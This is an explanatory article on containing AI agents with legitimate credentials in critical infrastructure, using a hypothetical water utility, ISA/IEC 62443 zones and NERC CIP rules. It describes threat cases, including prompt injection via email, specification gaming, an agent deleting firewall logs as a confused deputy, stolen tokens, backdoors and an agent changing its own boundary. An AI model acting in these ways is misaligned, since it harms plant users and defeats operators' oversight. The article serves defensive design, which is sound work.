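# Containing AI agents that hold legitimate credentials: network segmentation and controlled interfaces

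## What does it mean to contain an agent that is authorised to act?

Containing an AI agent means using controls outside the agent to limit what it can change and how much damage it can do. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, with limited continuous human direction. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, reports that such systems increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Operators in those sectors have long divided their networks so that a problem in one part does not spread to others. But an agent's owner gives it valid credentials, so a boundary that keeps intruders out may let the agent's harmful requests through along with its useful ones.

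### Agents, credentials and permission

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents by their capacity to decide and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. According to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), an agent consists of at least one generative model and scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools. The request covers only agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves. This sensibly excludes ordinary chatbots, because a person has to act on a chatbot's bad answer before it has any effect, whereas an agent's output may itself be a command that takes effect without that step.

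The definition has since changed mainly by using "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the draft had "AI". The new term appears on the project page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. The centre is still collecting comments on the project.

To act on another system, an agent needs a credential, such as a key, token, certificate or password, that proves an identity or carries a permission. The receiving system then checks who is asking (authentication) and what that identity may do (authorisation), two checks that people often confuse. NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before allowing access, and "process" can include software such as an agent. GovStack's *Terminology*, part of a specification for government digital services, describes authorisation as granting a subject rights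 over resources, for example through a role or a group.

Under these definitions, neither check covers the reason for a request. If the rules let a maintenance agent create work orders, it has authorised access whether it creates one sensible order or forty absurd ones. Authorised access means access that the system's rules permit, whether or not the owner would approve of that particular use.

A defender's job is to keep out anyone who has no credential. Keeping outsiders out doesn't limit a holder of a valid credential, so the defender has to ask what that holder could bring about. Gary Barlet argues in FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* that a valid login does not make the activity after it safe, so the question becomes how far the impact can spread. Barlet recommends network segmentation, which his employer, Illumio, sells, but his premise does not depend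 on the product.

Security staff already face this problem with people. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Defining Insider Threats*, defines the insider threat as the danger that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. CISA's insider is a person, so an agent fits the definition only by analogy. The analogy is weak on motive, because CISA's malicious insiders act for personal gain or out of grievance, and neither motive applies easily to software. It is much stronger on accidents, which CISA says organisations can reduce but not completely prevent.

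### A water utility with a maintenance agent

A hypothetical water utility uses an agent to help with maintenance. Its layout is simplified and its numbers are illustrative. Its engineers have segmented the network, which means they have divided it into parts and permit only named traffic between them. These four parts are zones, the industrial standards' word for groups of assets with shared security requirements. A demilitarised zone (DMZ) sits between the office systems and the plant as a buffer network, so the two sides need no direct connection.

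| Zone | What it holds | What the agent may do there |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | The agent's host; email | Run on its host; read email |
| DMZ | A copy of the process-data archive; a work-order service; a setpoint gateway | Read the archive copy; write work orders; request changes to the chlorine setpoint |
| Control | A job queue; a supervisory server; a chlorine-dosing controller | Nothing directly |
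| Safety | An independent trip against high chlorine | Nothing |

The setpoint is the chlorine concentration the dosing controller is set to hold, normally 1.0 milligram per litre. The agent cannot write the setpoint directly, so it sends a request to the gateway. If the gateway accepts it, the new value goes to the supervisory server, which writes it to the controller. The work-order service turns accepted work orders into jobs in the job queue, and the supervisory server runs those that need no technician, such as a pump test. The trip has its own sensor and stops dosing at 3.0 milligrams per litre, whatever the controller is doing.

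This is a reasonable design. No cable or firewall rule connects the agent's host to the control zone, and an intruder who took over the office email server would still need to take further steps to affect the chlorine.

### Four ways for valid access to do harm

Suppose a chlorine sensor fouls, and the archive shows 0.5 milligrams per litre when the water contains 1.0. The agent trusts the reading and requests a higher setpoint. It has made a mistake without anyone attacking the system. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that language models often make mistakes and may fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions. Access to good data only partly solves this problem, because an agent may still rely on what its model learned in training, often without any sign of this in its output.

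An agent can also read every sensor correctly and still pursue its goal in a way its owner does not want. Engineers call this specification gaming, which means meeting an objective as literally stated while defeating its purpose. In the directorate's example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they cause reboots. At the water utility, an agent told to reduce low-chlorine alarms could keep the setpoint needlessly high all year. NIST treats this as a security matter in its own right, and lists uncompromised models that threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity separately from models under attack.

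An adversary can use prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. The water utility's agent reads email, which anyone can send, so a message that looks like a supplier's bulletin might tell the agent to raise the setpoint. David C explains why this is hard to fix in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data. Programmers can stop it by using queries in which the database never interprets that field as a command. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, because it predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt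 injection the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection.

The attacker may be an employee. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a malicious employee who asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The employee has no authority over the logs, but the agent does, and it deletes them. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

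Agents identify themselves to services with secret keys or tokens. The directorate points out that attackers can steal these credentials when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. A thief with the maintenance agent's token can send setpoint requests from their own software. Careful training of the model cannot prevent these requests, because the model is not involved.

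NIST also lists poisoned training data and deliberate backdoors in models. These resemble prompt injection for the purpose of drawing boundaries, except that the attacker plants the hostile influence earlier.

At the setpoint gateway, all of this can look like the same well-formed request for more chlorine, made under the maintenance agent's identity. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, security chief at the identity company SailPoint, counts AI agents among insiders. He says that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account.

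### Which limits work against which cases

A limit on the request itself works without distinguishing an erring agent from a thief using its credentials. The gateway can refuse any setpoint above 1.5 milligrams per litre, whichever of them sends it. Limits on which services an identity may call and how many requests it may make in an hour work the same way, as does requiring a person's approval for certain actions. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends all these kinds of measures, starting with least privilege, the principle that an identity gets only the permissions its task needs.

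Other measures work mainly, or only, against credential theft. The directorate advises organisations to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and to demand a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. This makes a copied token much less useful. But the real agent can still produce a valid proof, even if its request is harmful. Attestation, in which software proves that it is running the expected and unmodified code, has the same limitation, because an agent that obeys a malicious email is still running the expected code.

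Some measures help against both a stolen credential and an erring agent. A credential that expires after a two-hour job also stops an erring agent from acting at midnight, provided that renewal requires a person to open a new job and not just a request from the agent. Segmentation also helps against theft, because a thief outside the utility cannot use the token without first getting onto a machine from which the DMZ accepts traffic. Instructions to the model, filters on incoming text and a second model that reviews the agent's plans may help in every case where the agent itself is acting. But if they run only inside the agent's software, they do not stop a thief who uses the credential without running that software.

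### Containment as a bound

Containing an authorised agent means limiting its reach and the harm it can do within that reach. An agent's reach is every system it can change, directly or through services that act on its requests.

The words after "directly" account for most of the agent's reach. The water utility's agent connects to two services that accept changes from it, the work-order service and the setpoint gateway. Its requests then pass to the job queue, the supervisory server and the dosing controller, so these are also within its reach, even though they are all in a zone where the agent has no connection. The safety trip is outside its reach because no service carries anything from the agent to it. The email and the archive copy are also outside because the agent only reads them, although outsiders can send it instructions by email.

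The harm within that reach is a worst case. It covers every sequence of requests that the rules allow, including sequences that the agent has never produced and probably never would. Write *S* for the set of those sequences, *h*(*s*) for the harm that follows from a sequence *s*, and *L* for the largest loss that the operator can accept. The agent is contained if

max *h*(*s*) ≤ *L*, for *s* in *S*.

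Sequences of requests matter because small changes add up. If a gateway limits each request to a rise of 0.1 milligrams per litre, twenty requests can still raise the concentration from 1.0 to 3.0 unless something also limits the total. David C describes the same kind of worst case for prompt injection, saying that designers should assume an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

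On that test, the water utility's layout contains the agent in only one direction. If the setpoint climbs, the trip stops dosing at 3.0 milligrams per litre, as long as its sensor works. If the setpoint falls to 0.1, the trip does nothing, because it only guards against high chlorine. The utility then sends out water with very little disinfectant. Any lower limit has to come from something other than the trip.

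A limit on an agent also does little if the agent can change it. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises organisations to bar agents from changing their own privileges, and to have designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

Preventing bad decisions is separate from containment. Better training, clearer objectives and filters against injected text make a harmful request less likely, but they don't change *S* or the worst case. Booth and colleagues ask industry separately what helps to prevent prompt injection and what can minimise its impact once it has happened. OpenAI made a similar distinction in August 2026, when it described a two-week pause in part of its model training and named monitoring, alignment and containment as the safeguards it was strengthening. Alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what its developers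 intend, is a form of prevention.

Detection, which OpenAI calls "monitoring", reduces harm only if somebody notices the problem while they can still intervene. That is difficult when the agent holds valid credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that actions under a trusted agent's identity leave audit logs that look legitimate, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Barlet, in FedScoop, cites a US defence counterintelligence bulletin in which 44% of the organisations surveyed had little or no visibility into what their AI agents were doing. Containment gives investigators more time to understand an incident because it limits how far the incident can spread.

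Containment makes an agent less useful. An agent with no reach is perfectly contained but can do no maintenance, and any sequence that the operator removes from *S* might later turn out to be the right one. Booth and colleagues consider it an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. Sometimes no useful setting will bring the worst case below *L*. For a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Summarising the archive might qualify, but requesting changes to the chlorine setpoint almost certainly does not.

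## How do security standards divide critical infrastructure into zones?

The water utility's four zones follow a pattern that engineers designed for ordinary software and human staff. Standards bodies later developed the pattern into a method, and regulators have made one version mandatory for the North American power grid. All versions treat operational technology (OT), the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, separately from office information technology (IT), because an OT failure can injure people or damage equipment.

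### The Purdue model

Theodore Williams and colleagues at Purdue University published the best-known layout in the early 1990s. They wanted to plan how factory computers should exchange information, and security was not their main concern. Their model sorts systems by function, with the physical process at the bottom and the business at the top. Security engineers later adopted it because each level is usually further from the equipment and closer to the internet than the one below.

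| Level | Function | Typical systems |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Company-wide network | Internet access, shared services |
| 4 | Site business | Email, planning, scheduling |
| 3.5 | DMZ | Copies of plant data, remote-access servers |
| 3 | Site operations | Process-data archive, job scheduling |
| 2 | Supervision | Operator screens, supervisory servers |
| 1 | Basic control | Controllers |
| 0 | Physical process | Sensors, pumps, valves |

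The DMZ at Level 3.5 was added later. The usual rule allows traffic only between neighbouring levels, so each boundary is another obstacle for an intruder. A connection from the office ends in the DMZ, and a separate connection continues to the levels below.

The model is less useful for showing what an agent can affect. The maintenance agent runs on a Level 4 machine, but its work orders can take effect at Level 1, because the work-order service, the job queue and the supervisory server pass them down. Each step connects neighbouring levels, as the rule requires. To find out what the agent can affect, an engineer has to trace its requests to the equipment.

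A level can also include devices that pose different risks. The controllers for a plant's chlorine dosing and ventilation both belong at Level 1, although a fault in the dosing could do far more harm.

### Zones and conduits in ISA/IEC 62443

ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, groups equipment by its security needs. The International Society of Automation and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish the series. It is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator makes it compulsory. Part 3-2, *Security risk assessment for system design* (2020), contains the method for drawing zones:

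1. The engineers define the system under consideration. They draw its outer boundary and list every way in. At the water utility they have to decide whether the agent's host belongs inside. If they leave it out, they will assess the agent's requests but may overlook the email that can steer it.
2. They make a first estimate of risk, asking what the worst outcome would be if someone interfered with the system and no safeguards were in place.
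3. They group assets into zones by criteria such as risk, function, location and who is responsible for them. Business systems must be separate from control systems, and safety systems must be separate from both. The standard also recommends separate zones for wireless devices, temporarily connected devices and devices that connect through outside networks. An agent that runs in a supplier's cloud would probably belong with the externally connected devices.
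4. They identify the conduits, the groups of communication channels that join the zones, and record what each one carries.
5. They compare the first estimate with the risk that the owner can tolerate. Wherever it is too high, they assess threats, vulnerabilities, consequences and likelihood in detail.
6. They set a target security level for each zone and conduit, then add safeguards until the remaining risk is tolerable. The owner approves the result.

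The detailed assessment in ISA/IEC 62443 combines consequence with likelihood, so a low estimate of likelihood can make a severe outcome look tolerable. The test of containment uses the worst case, however improbable. Engineers can estimate how likely a pump is to fail from decades of failure records. Nobody has comparable records for an AI agent in a treatment plant, and a year of good behaviour could be a poor guide if the model changes. For agents, it is therefore safer to design around the worst case from the second step.

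### Seven requirements and four levels

The series sorts security measures under seven foundational requirements. A setpoint request from the maintenance agent touches nearly all of them.

| Foundational requirement | Question for the setpoint request |
|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Did the maintenance agent send it? |
| Use control | May this agent request setpoint changes? |
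| System integrity | Is the message well formed, and is the software that handles it unaltered? |
| Data confidentiality | Could an outsider read it? (For a setpoint, this hardly matters.) |
| Restricted data flow | Did it arrive through the permitted conduit? |
| Timely response to events | Does a log record it, and can someone act on the log? |
| Resource availability | Would a flood of such requests stop the plant working? |

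A harmful request from the genuine agent can satisfy all of these. If the operator sets no limits on the value, a request for 2.9 milligrams per litre passes just as one for 1.1 does.

Each requirement comes in four strengths, the security levels. Level 0 means no particular protection.

| Level | Violation | Attacker's resources | Attacker's skills | Attacker's motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
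| 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional, by simple means | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Intentional, by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Intentional, by sophisticated means | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

The scale ranks people who break rules, and an agent with a valid credential breaks none when it requests more chlorine, so it has no obvious place on the scale. Its mistakes fit best at Level 1. Part 3-3 (2013), which lists technical requirements for systems, illustrates that level with an operator who can change a setpoint to a value outside the limits engineers have set. The example applies equally to an agent.

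But Level 1 is a poor choice for an agent. Part 3-3 requires stronger controls against more capable attackers, and several of the controls needed for an agent appear only at the higher levels. At Level 1, a system has to identify human users and enforce their permissions. The requirement to authenticate software starts at Level 2, and the requirement to identify each program uniquely starts at Level 3. Level 4 adds dual approval for actions that could seriously affect the process. An operator who chooses Level 1 because the agent is merely error-prone could end up with a gateway that cannot distinguish the agent from any other program.

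Prompt injection also undermines the scale. Emailing the agent takes simple means and generic skills, so the sender looks like a Level 2 attacker. But the agent that obeys the email has the plant's data, a valid credential and perhaps a good knowledge of control systems, so its request may be as competent as a Level 3 attacker's.

Operators can still use the levels if they first decide which controls the agent's worst case requires, then set a target that includes them. A target can specify a separate level for each of the standard's seven foundational requirements, so an operator could require Level 4 for use control, to get dual approval, and leave data confidentiality at Level 1.

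### Binding rules for the power grid

Grid operators in North America have less freedom to choose. In the United States, the Federal Power Act lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify a body to write reliability standards, which become mandatory once FERC approves them. The certified body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), enforces the standards under FERC's oversight, as FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) describes. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover companies such as transmission operators and generator owners. They do not cover a company that only treats and supplies water, so the water utility can use the CIP rules as a model but does not have to follow them.

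NERC decides what to protect by looking at consequences. Under its *CIP Definitions* (2024), a device is one of the grid's critical cyber assets if its loss, degradation or misuse would harm equipment needed for reliable operation within 15 minutes. "Misuse" can cover a harmful command from a valid user as well as one from an intruder, so consequences are a better starting point for agents than a ranking of attackers. On a plain reading, a computer whose agent could open circuit breakers would qualify even if its owner trusted the agent.

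NERC sorts systems into high, medium and low impact. Under CIP-005, operators must protect high- and medium-impact systems with an electronic security perimeter. The version now in force, CIP-005-7, defines this as the logical border around the network that connects those systems. Traffic crosses the border at electronic access points, such as firewall ports. Low-impact systems fall under CIP-003. FERC (2026) approved a new version of that standard, which requires operators to authenticate remote users because an attacker could use many small systems in one coordinated attack.

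In March 2026 FERC also approved CIP-005-8, which lets an operator either keep a perimeter around a network or define the perimeter by access points placed anywhere, even at a single system. NERC's non-binding *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-005-8* (2024) explains that the standard no longer prescribes where on a network the controls must be. Systems must still have the perimeter's protection, but they no longer have to "reside within" it.

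Under both versions, operators permit the communications they need and deny the rest. CIP-005-8 explicitly requires them to record a reason for granting access, but nobody has to give a reason for each request made under that permission. For example, "The agent submits setpoint changes" would justify a rule at the access point, and that rule would allow every later request of that kind, whether or not the change was sensible.

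CIP-005-8 also requires operators to restrict what can connect to the administrative interfaces that configure the perimeter. A network-maintenance agent with access to those interfaces could remove the boundary that contains it.

Signals that must trip a breaker within a few cycles of the power supply are exempt from the perimeter controls, because the delay could prevent them from working. This exemption doesn't cover ordinary supervisory traffic, which typically repeats every two seconds or more slowly. A maintenance agent's requests can usually wait even longer, so the need for speed doesn't justify letting them bypass the boundary. Operators may also depart from some requirements that a device can't meet, if they find an equally effective alternative. FERC was concerned that operators could grant themselves this exception without telling anyone, so it ordered NERC to set criteria for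 the exception and make operators report its use.

Published accounts disagree on when the new version takes effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028, while Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) gives 1 July 2028. The July date fits the order, which sets the date at the start of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after the order took effect on 26 May 2026. Operators may adopt the new standards as early as late November 2026.

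### Is an agent's session remote access?

CIP-005 has stricter rules for people who connect from outside. Their sessions must pass through an intermediate system, a machine that restricts remote access to authorised users. The connection to it must be encrypted or similarly protected, and users must prove their identity with more than one factor, such as a password and a code from a phone. CIP-005-8 adds that traffic from the intermediate system must also pass through the perimeter, in case someone compromises that machine.

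These rules apply only to "interactive remote access". NERC's current and revised definitions both describe this as user-initiated access "by a person" and exclude system-to-system process communication. Neither mentions AI agents. How the definition applies to an agent depends on how the session begins.

If an engineer opens a remote session and lets an agent type the commands, the rules for interactive remote access very probably apply, because a person initiated the access. The engineer passes the identity check, and the agent then acts inside the engineer's session.

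An agent that connects every night on a schedule does not meet the definition, which calls for a person, because no person initiates the session. On the most natural reading, its connection is system-to-system traffic. There is still a policy argument for treating the agent like a human operator, since it chooses its next command much as an operator would, whereas "process communication" could be read as a fixed exchange between machines, such as a control centre polling a substation.

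Many real cases would fall between these two. An engineer might ask an agent in the morning to investigate a faulty relay, and the agent might open the connection that afternoon. Either classification is defensible because the engineer started the task but the agent started the session. NERC does not appear to have ruled on the question. A commentary on Energy Central explains that almost all the CIP standards were written before generative AI was important, so they contain nothing for or against it.

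If the scheduled agent counts as a system, it does not have to meet the requirements for an intermediate system and multi-factor authentication, which would apply to a person sending the same commands. The perimeter rules still apply, so the agent's traffic needs the operator's permission and a stated reason. If the agent belongs to a vendor, the operator must also be able to detect and disable its active sessions. *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3* (Ferris, 2025), a presentation for Texas RE, the body that monitors compliance in Texas, includes both a vendor's remote users and its remote systems in this requirement.

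An operator could also put the agent on a machine inside the perimeter. Communication that starts there is not interactive remote access under either wording, even if a person initiates it. Other requirements would apply to the machine as a protected asset, but the agent could send commands to other machines there without passing through an intermediate system. Until NERC settles the matter, a cautious operator would treat every agent session from outside as if a person had opened it, and would keep agents off machines inside the perimeter.

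### Monitoring inside the perimeter

NERC's *CIP-015-1* covers traffic between systems already inside the boundary, whereas CIP-005 mostly covers what crosses it. Operators must collect data on connections, devices and communications inside the perimeter, have a method for detecting anomalous activity, and evaluate what they find. They must also protect the data from unauthorised deletion or change. The rules apply to high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach.

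Comparing traffic with a baseline can help operators detect an intruder who starts scanning machines that normally receive no connections. It helps less against an agent that has worked on the network for a month, because the agent's connections are now part of the baseline. A harmful setpoint request uses the same connection and message format as a useful one, so analysts would need to know something about the water's chemistry to tell them apart.

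NERC requires operators to keep network monitoring data only for activity they have judged anomalous, and only until they have finished dealing with it. If an agent's harmful session looks normal at the time, the operator may have lawfully deleted the data before anyone suspects the session. An operator that admits an agent should therefore keep a full record of the agent's traffic for longer than the standard requires.

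FERC has since ordered NERC to extend monitoring beyond the perimeter to the systems that control electronic and physical access. FERC (2025) clarified that the environment to be protected includes these systems but not a company's whole network. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025), FERC was concerned that attackers could compromise these systems and then enter the perimeter by disguising their traffic as trusted communication. Agents with valid credentials present a similar problem, but their communications are trusted without any disguise.

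Dragos reports that FERC approved the extended standard, CIP-015-2, on 10 August 2026. None of these monitoring duties is enforceable yet. CIP-015-1 takes effect for control centres on 1 October 2028, and the wider rules follow in stages until October 2031. Dragos found adequate network monitoring in only 46% of the OT environments it assessed. The company sells monitoring and its clients may not be typical, but the long timetable suggests that regulators also expect operators to need years to comply.

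### Guidance on segmentation and zero trust

Operators outside the grid rely more on guidance. The main American reference is NIST's Special Publication 800-82 Revision 3, the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), by Keith Stouffer and colleagues. The guide recommends separating the OT network from the corporate network, with a DMZ between them and firewall rules that block whatever the operator has not expressly allowed. When deciding where to draw the boundaries between segments, operators can consider who manages the systems, how trusted and how critical those systems are, and how much traffic would cross each boundary.

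A newer guide, *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, applies zero trust to the same networks. CISA published it in April 2026 with the Departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. Zero trust is the principle that a system should not trust a request merely because of where it comes from. The agencies describe it as continuously validating access by identity, context and risk, on the assumption that a breach has already occurred. The guide is mainly for US government organisations, but other operators can choose to follow it.

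Security designs that assume a breach suit agents better than those that rely on a perimeter, because an agent starts with access. But an agent with legitimate credentials passes every identity check, so access decisions must also consider context and risk. For example, a system could block a request to change a setpoint when the sensor behind the request has failed a calibration check. Someone who understands the process being controlled has to write that rule.

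Zero trust is also harder to apply close to the equipment. CISA and its partners reject the blanket use of IT methods in OT, where systems often run continuously for decades and a security check that interrupts them can cause harm. Stouffer and colleagues suggest applying zero trust mainly at the upper Purdue levels and in the DMZ, because many controllers cannot support the necessary technology. CISA and its partners also note that most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption. A controller on such a network generally cannot verify who sent a command, so that check has to happen at the boundary above it.

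The agencies still regard segmentation as one of the most effective controls in OT. They advise operators to identify functional boundaries in the plant and restrict communication across them. Each zone should be able to sustain its critical functions without outside networks. Data should flow mainly outwards, with as few inbound connections as possible, and hardware such as a data diode can enforce the direction. An agent that only reads and summarises plant data fits this design easily because its output doesn't have to go back in, but one that changes setpoints needs an inbound path. The agencies warn that excessive traffic into an OT network, "particularly external commands", may be a sign of poor segmentation.

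Operators can also draw boundaries inside a zone, which the agencies call microsegmentation. It can separate safety systems from control systems, or set read and write permissions for a single data point in a controller. For example, if the chlorine setpoint and the alarm limit are separate data points, a service could be allowed to change the setpoint but not to silence the alarm by changing its limit. The operator would still need a separate limit on the value the service writes, because permission to write the setpoint covers any value, whether 1.1 or 2.9.

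None of this justifies trusting the network layout by itself. The agencies point out that someone can bridge an air gap, the physical separation of a network from all others, and that loose access rules can defeat the isolation a design is meant to provide. They therefore tell operators to avoid products whose makers assume security "through air-gapping or segmented architecture alone". This should rule out an agent whose supplier offers no limits of its own and simply advises customers to install it behind a firewall. It should also rule out a work-order service that accepts any request from the DMZ on the assumption that only trusted systems can reach it.

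### The water utility's zones and conduits

The water utility's engineers used the ISA/IEC 62443 method and included the agent's host in the system under consideration. Their levels and targets are illustrative, like the rest of the example. The enterprise zone is at Purdue Level 4 and the DMZ at Level 3.5. The control zone spans three levels, with the job queue at Level 3, the supervisory server at Level 2 and the dosing controller at Level 1. Accepted setpoints go straight from the DMZ to the supervisory server, which breaks the usual Purdue rule against skipping levels. The trip has its own safety zone, although by function it would share Levels 0 and 1 with ordinary sensors and controllers.

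Four conduits join these zones to each other and to the outside.

| Conduit | Carried inwards | Carried outwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internet–enterprise | Email from anyone | Staff email |
| Enterprise–DMZ | Archive queries, work orders and setpoint requests from the agent | Archive data and replies |
| DMZ–control | Accepted work orders, to the job queue; accepted setpoints, to the supervisory server | Process data, for the archive copy |
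| Control–safety | Nothing | Trip status, for the operators' screens |

The trip stops the dosing pump through its own wiring, so it needs no message from the control zone. The control zone also keeps working if the engineers disconnect the DMZ. The controller keeps dosing at the last accepted setpoint, and the plant loses only the agent's help.

The engineers set a general target security level of 2 for the DMZ and control zone and 3 for the safety zone. The one exception is identification and authentication in the DMZ, which they raise to 3 because at level 2 the gateway would not have to distinguish the maintenance agent from another program with the same kind of access.

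The layout follows the April 2026 guidance except that the DMZ–control conduit carries commands inwards. The engineers have restricted the setpoint path by letting the gateway write only one data point, the chlorine setpoint. Work orders have no equivalent restriction. The supervisory server runs the resulting jobs with its own permissions, which cover every pump and controller in the zone.

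## What can a controlled interface check before it lets a request through?

The water utility's setpoint gateway is a controlled interface, a boundary mechanism that enforces policy on the information passing between two security domains. A security domain is a set of systems under one security policy, such as the utility's DMZ or its control zone. A controlled interface can only enforce rules about data it reads. If it reads only network addresses, it can refuse a request from an unknown machine but not a request for an unsafe chlorine level.

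### The term and its origin

NIST's online glossary gives two official US definitions of a controlled interface. In the older one, it is a boundary with mechanisms that enforce security policies and control the flow of information between interconnected systems. This definition comes from the 2015 edition of CNSSI 4009, the glossary of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for the government's classified and military networks.

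The other definition is in Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. It is nearly identical but has "an interface to a system" instead of "a boundary". That wording suits a check in front of a single system, such as the setpoint gateway in front of the supervisory server. Neither definition specifies what the mechanisms must inspect, so a simple firewall and an elaborate message checker both qualify.

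The term "controlled interface" is most common in cross-domain systems. Military and intelligence agencies separate networks by classification, but their staff still have to move information between them. Staff on a secret network may need public weather data, and a commander may want to release part of a secret report to an ally. CNSSI 4009 defines a cross-domain solution as a form of controlled interface for accessing or transferring information between security domains. An access solution lets an analyst look at another network without moving any data, while a transfer solution inspects data and moves it across. The setpoint gateway is a small transfer solution, although the utility worries mostly about what gets in and the agencies about what gets out.

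### Secrecy, integrity and the direction of flow

Computer scientists worked out general rules for such transfers in the 1970s. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning gives every program and every store of information a label, and orders the labels so that *a* ≤ *b* means information may flow from label *a* to label *b*. For example, unclassified ≤ secret, because unclassified information may flow into a secret file.

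Some labels cannot be ranked against each other. A secret naval file should not flow to someone cleared only for secret nuclear work, and vice versa. In a lattice, any two labels still have a least upper bound, the lowest label to which both may flow. Here it is "secret, naval and nuclear", and a report that draws on both a naval and a nuclear file must carry that label. The labels of everything a program has read therefore determine the label of whatever it writes.

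David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the research organisation MITRE, had already written rules of this kind for secrecy in 1973. Their model bars a program from reading data above its own level and from writing to a place below it. The ban on writing to a lower level deals with programs that contain hidden instructions. Such a program runs with a cleared user's authority, so it can legitimately open secret files, but the ban stops it from copying them somewhere public, even if nobody detects the instructions. An AI agent under prompt injection presents much the same problem.

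Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules in 1977 to protect integrity, the trustworthiness of data and of the programs that use it.

| | Bell-LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| A higher label means | More secret | More trustworthy |
| A program may read | At its own level or below | At its own level or above |
| A program may write | At its own level or above | At its own level or below |
| Information flows | Upwards | Downwards |

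A control system needs Biba's integrity rules far more than Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules. If the engineers gave the control zone the highest label under the secrecy rules, the plant could not send its chlorine readings to the office, but any office computer could write to the dosing controller. Under the integrity rules, the same labels would let the readings out and block commands from the office.

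For OT communications, CISA and its partners similarly rank integrity and authentication above encryption, which can add delay. Digital signatures can provide both integrity and authentication, but they protect integrity in a narrower sense than Biba's, because a signature shows only who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way.

Biba's rules do not allow the maintenance agent to work as the utility wants. Under the strict version of the model, the agent must either stop reading outsiders' email or take that email's low label, and a program with that label may not write to the plant. Biba also described a "low-water-mark" version, in which a program may read anything but its label falls to the lowest level it has read. If *i* stands for integrity, then once the agent opens an email,

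new *i*(agent) = min(old *i*(agent), *i*(email)).

Reading even one supplier bulletin would stop the agent from requesting setpoints, at least until someone restarted it with an empty memory. This is inconvenient but logical, because the bulletin's sender may have influenced anything the agent writes afterward.

The utility still wants the requests, so it has to make an exception, which security engineers call endorsement. A trusted component checks low-integrity information and then passes it on with a higher integrity label. The equivalent for secrecy is declassification, as when an officer removes the sensitive parts of a report before releasing it. The setpoint gateway endorses one number after checking that it is within limits the engineers chose, but this check cannot establish that the plant needs the change.

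### What each mechanism inspects

CISA and its partners list firewalls, jump hosts, secure gateways and data diodes as ways to segment an OT network. They use "controlled interfaces" only for secure gateways, but broader official definitions of the term cover most or all of the list. Content guards, which come from cross-domain systems, inspect messages most closely. The mechanisms would respond differently if the maintenance agent used a valid credential to request 2.9 milligrams of chlorine per litre.

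| Mechanism | What it inspects | The request for 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Addresses and ports | Passes |
| Jump host | Identity and session | Passes |
| Protocol-aware gateway | Command and target | Passes, if the agent may write the setpoint |
| Content guard | Structure and values | Fails, if the guard has a lower maximum |
| Data diode, pointing outwards | Nothing; it fixes the direction | Fails, as a request for 1.1 would |

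A firewall checks each connection's addresses, protocol and ports (numbers that direct traffic to a particular program) against a list of rules. Once it admits a connection from the agent's host to the setpoint gateway, the agent can use every function the gateway offers on that port. If the gateway's settings page shared a port with its request service, a rule meant for requests would expose the settings too. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, concludes from the company's own agents that a list of approved destinations is better understood as a grant of capabilities, because the agent can use any function it can reach there.

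A jump host, like the intermediate system in NERC's rules, is a hardened machine through which all remote sessions must pass. CISA and its partners strongly recommend jump hosts because they add user authentication to old networks that have none. Some jump hosts can also record sessions and restrict them to certain hours. But during a permitted session, an agent can run any command its account allows, and the recording mainly helps investigators afterwards. According to CISA and its partners, monitors inside the network don't usually reveal abuse of remote access until harmful commands begin.

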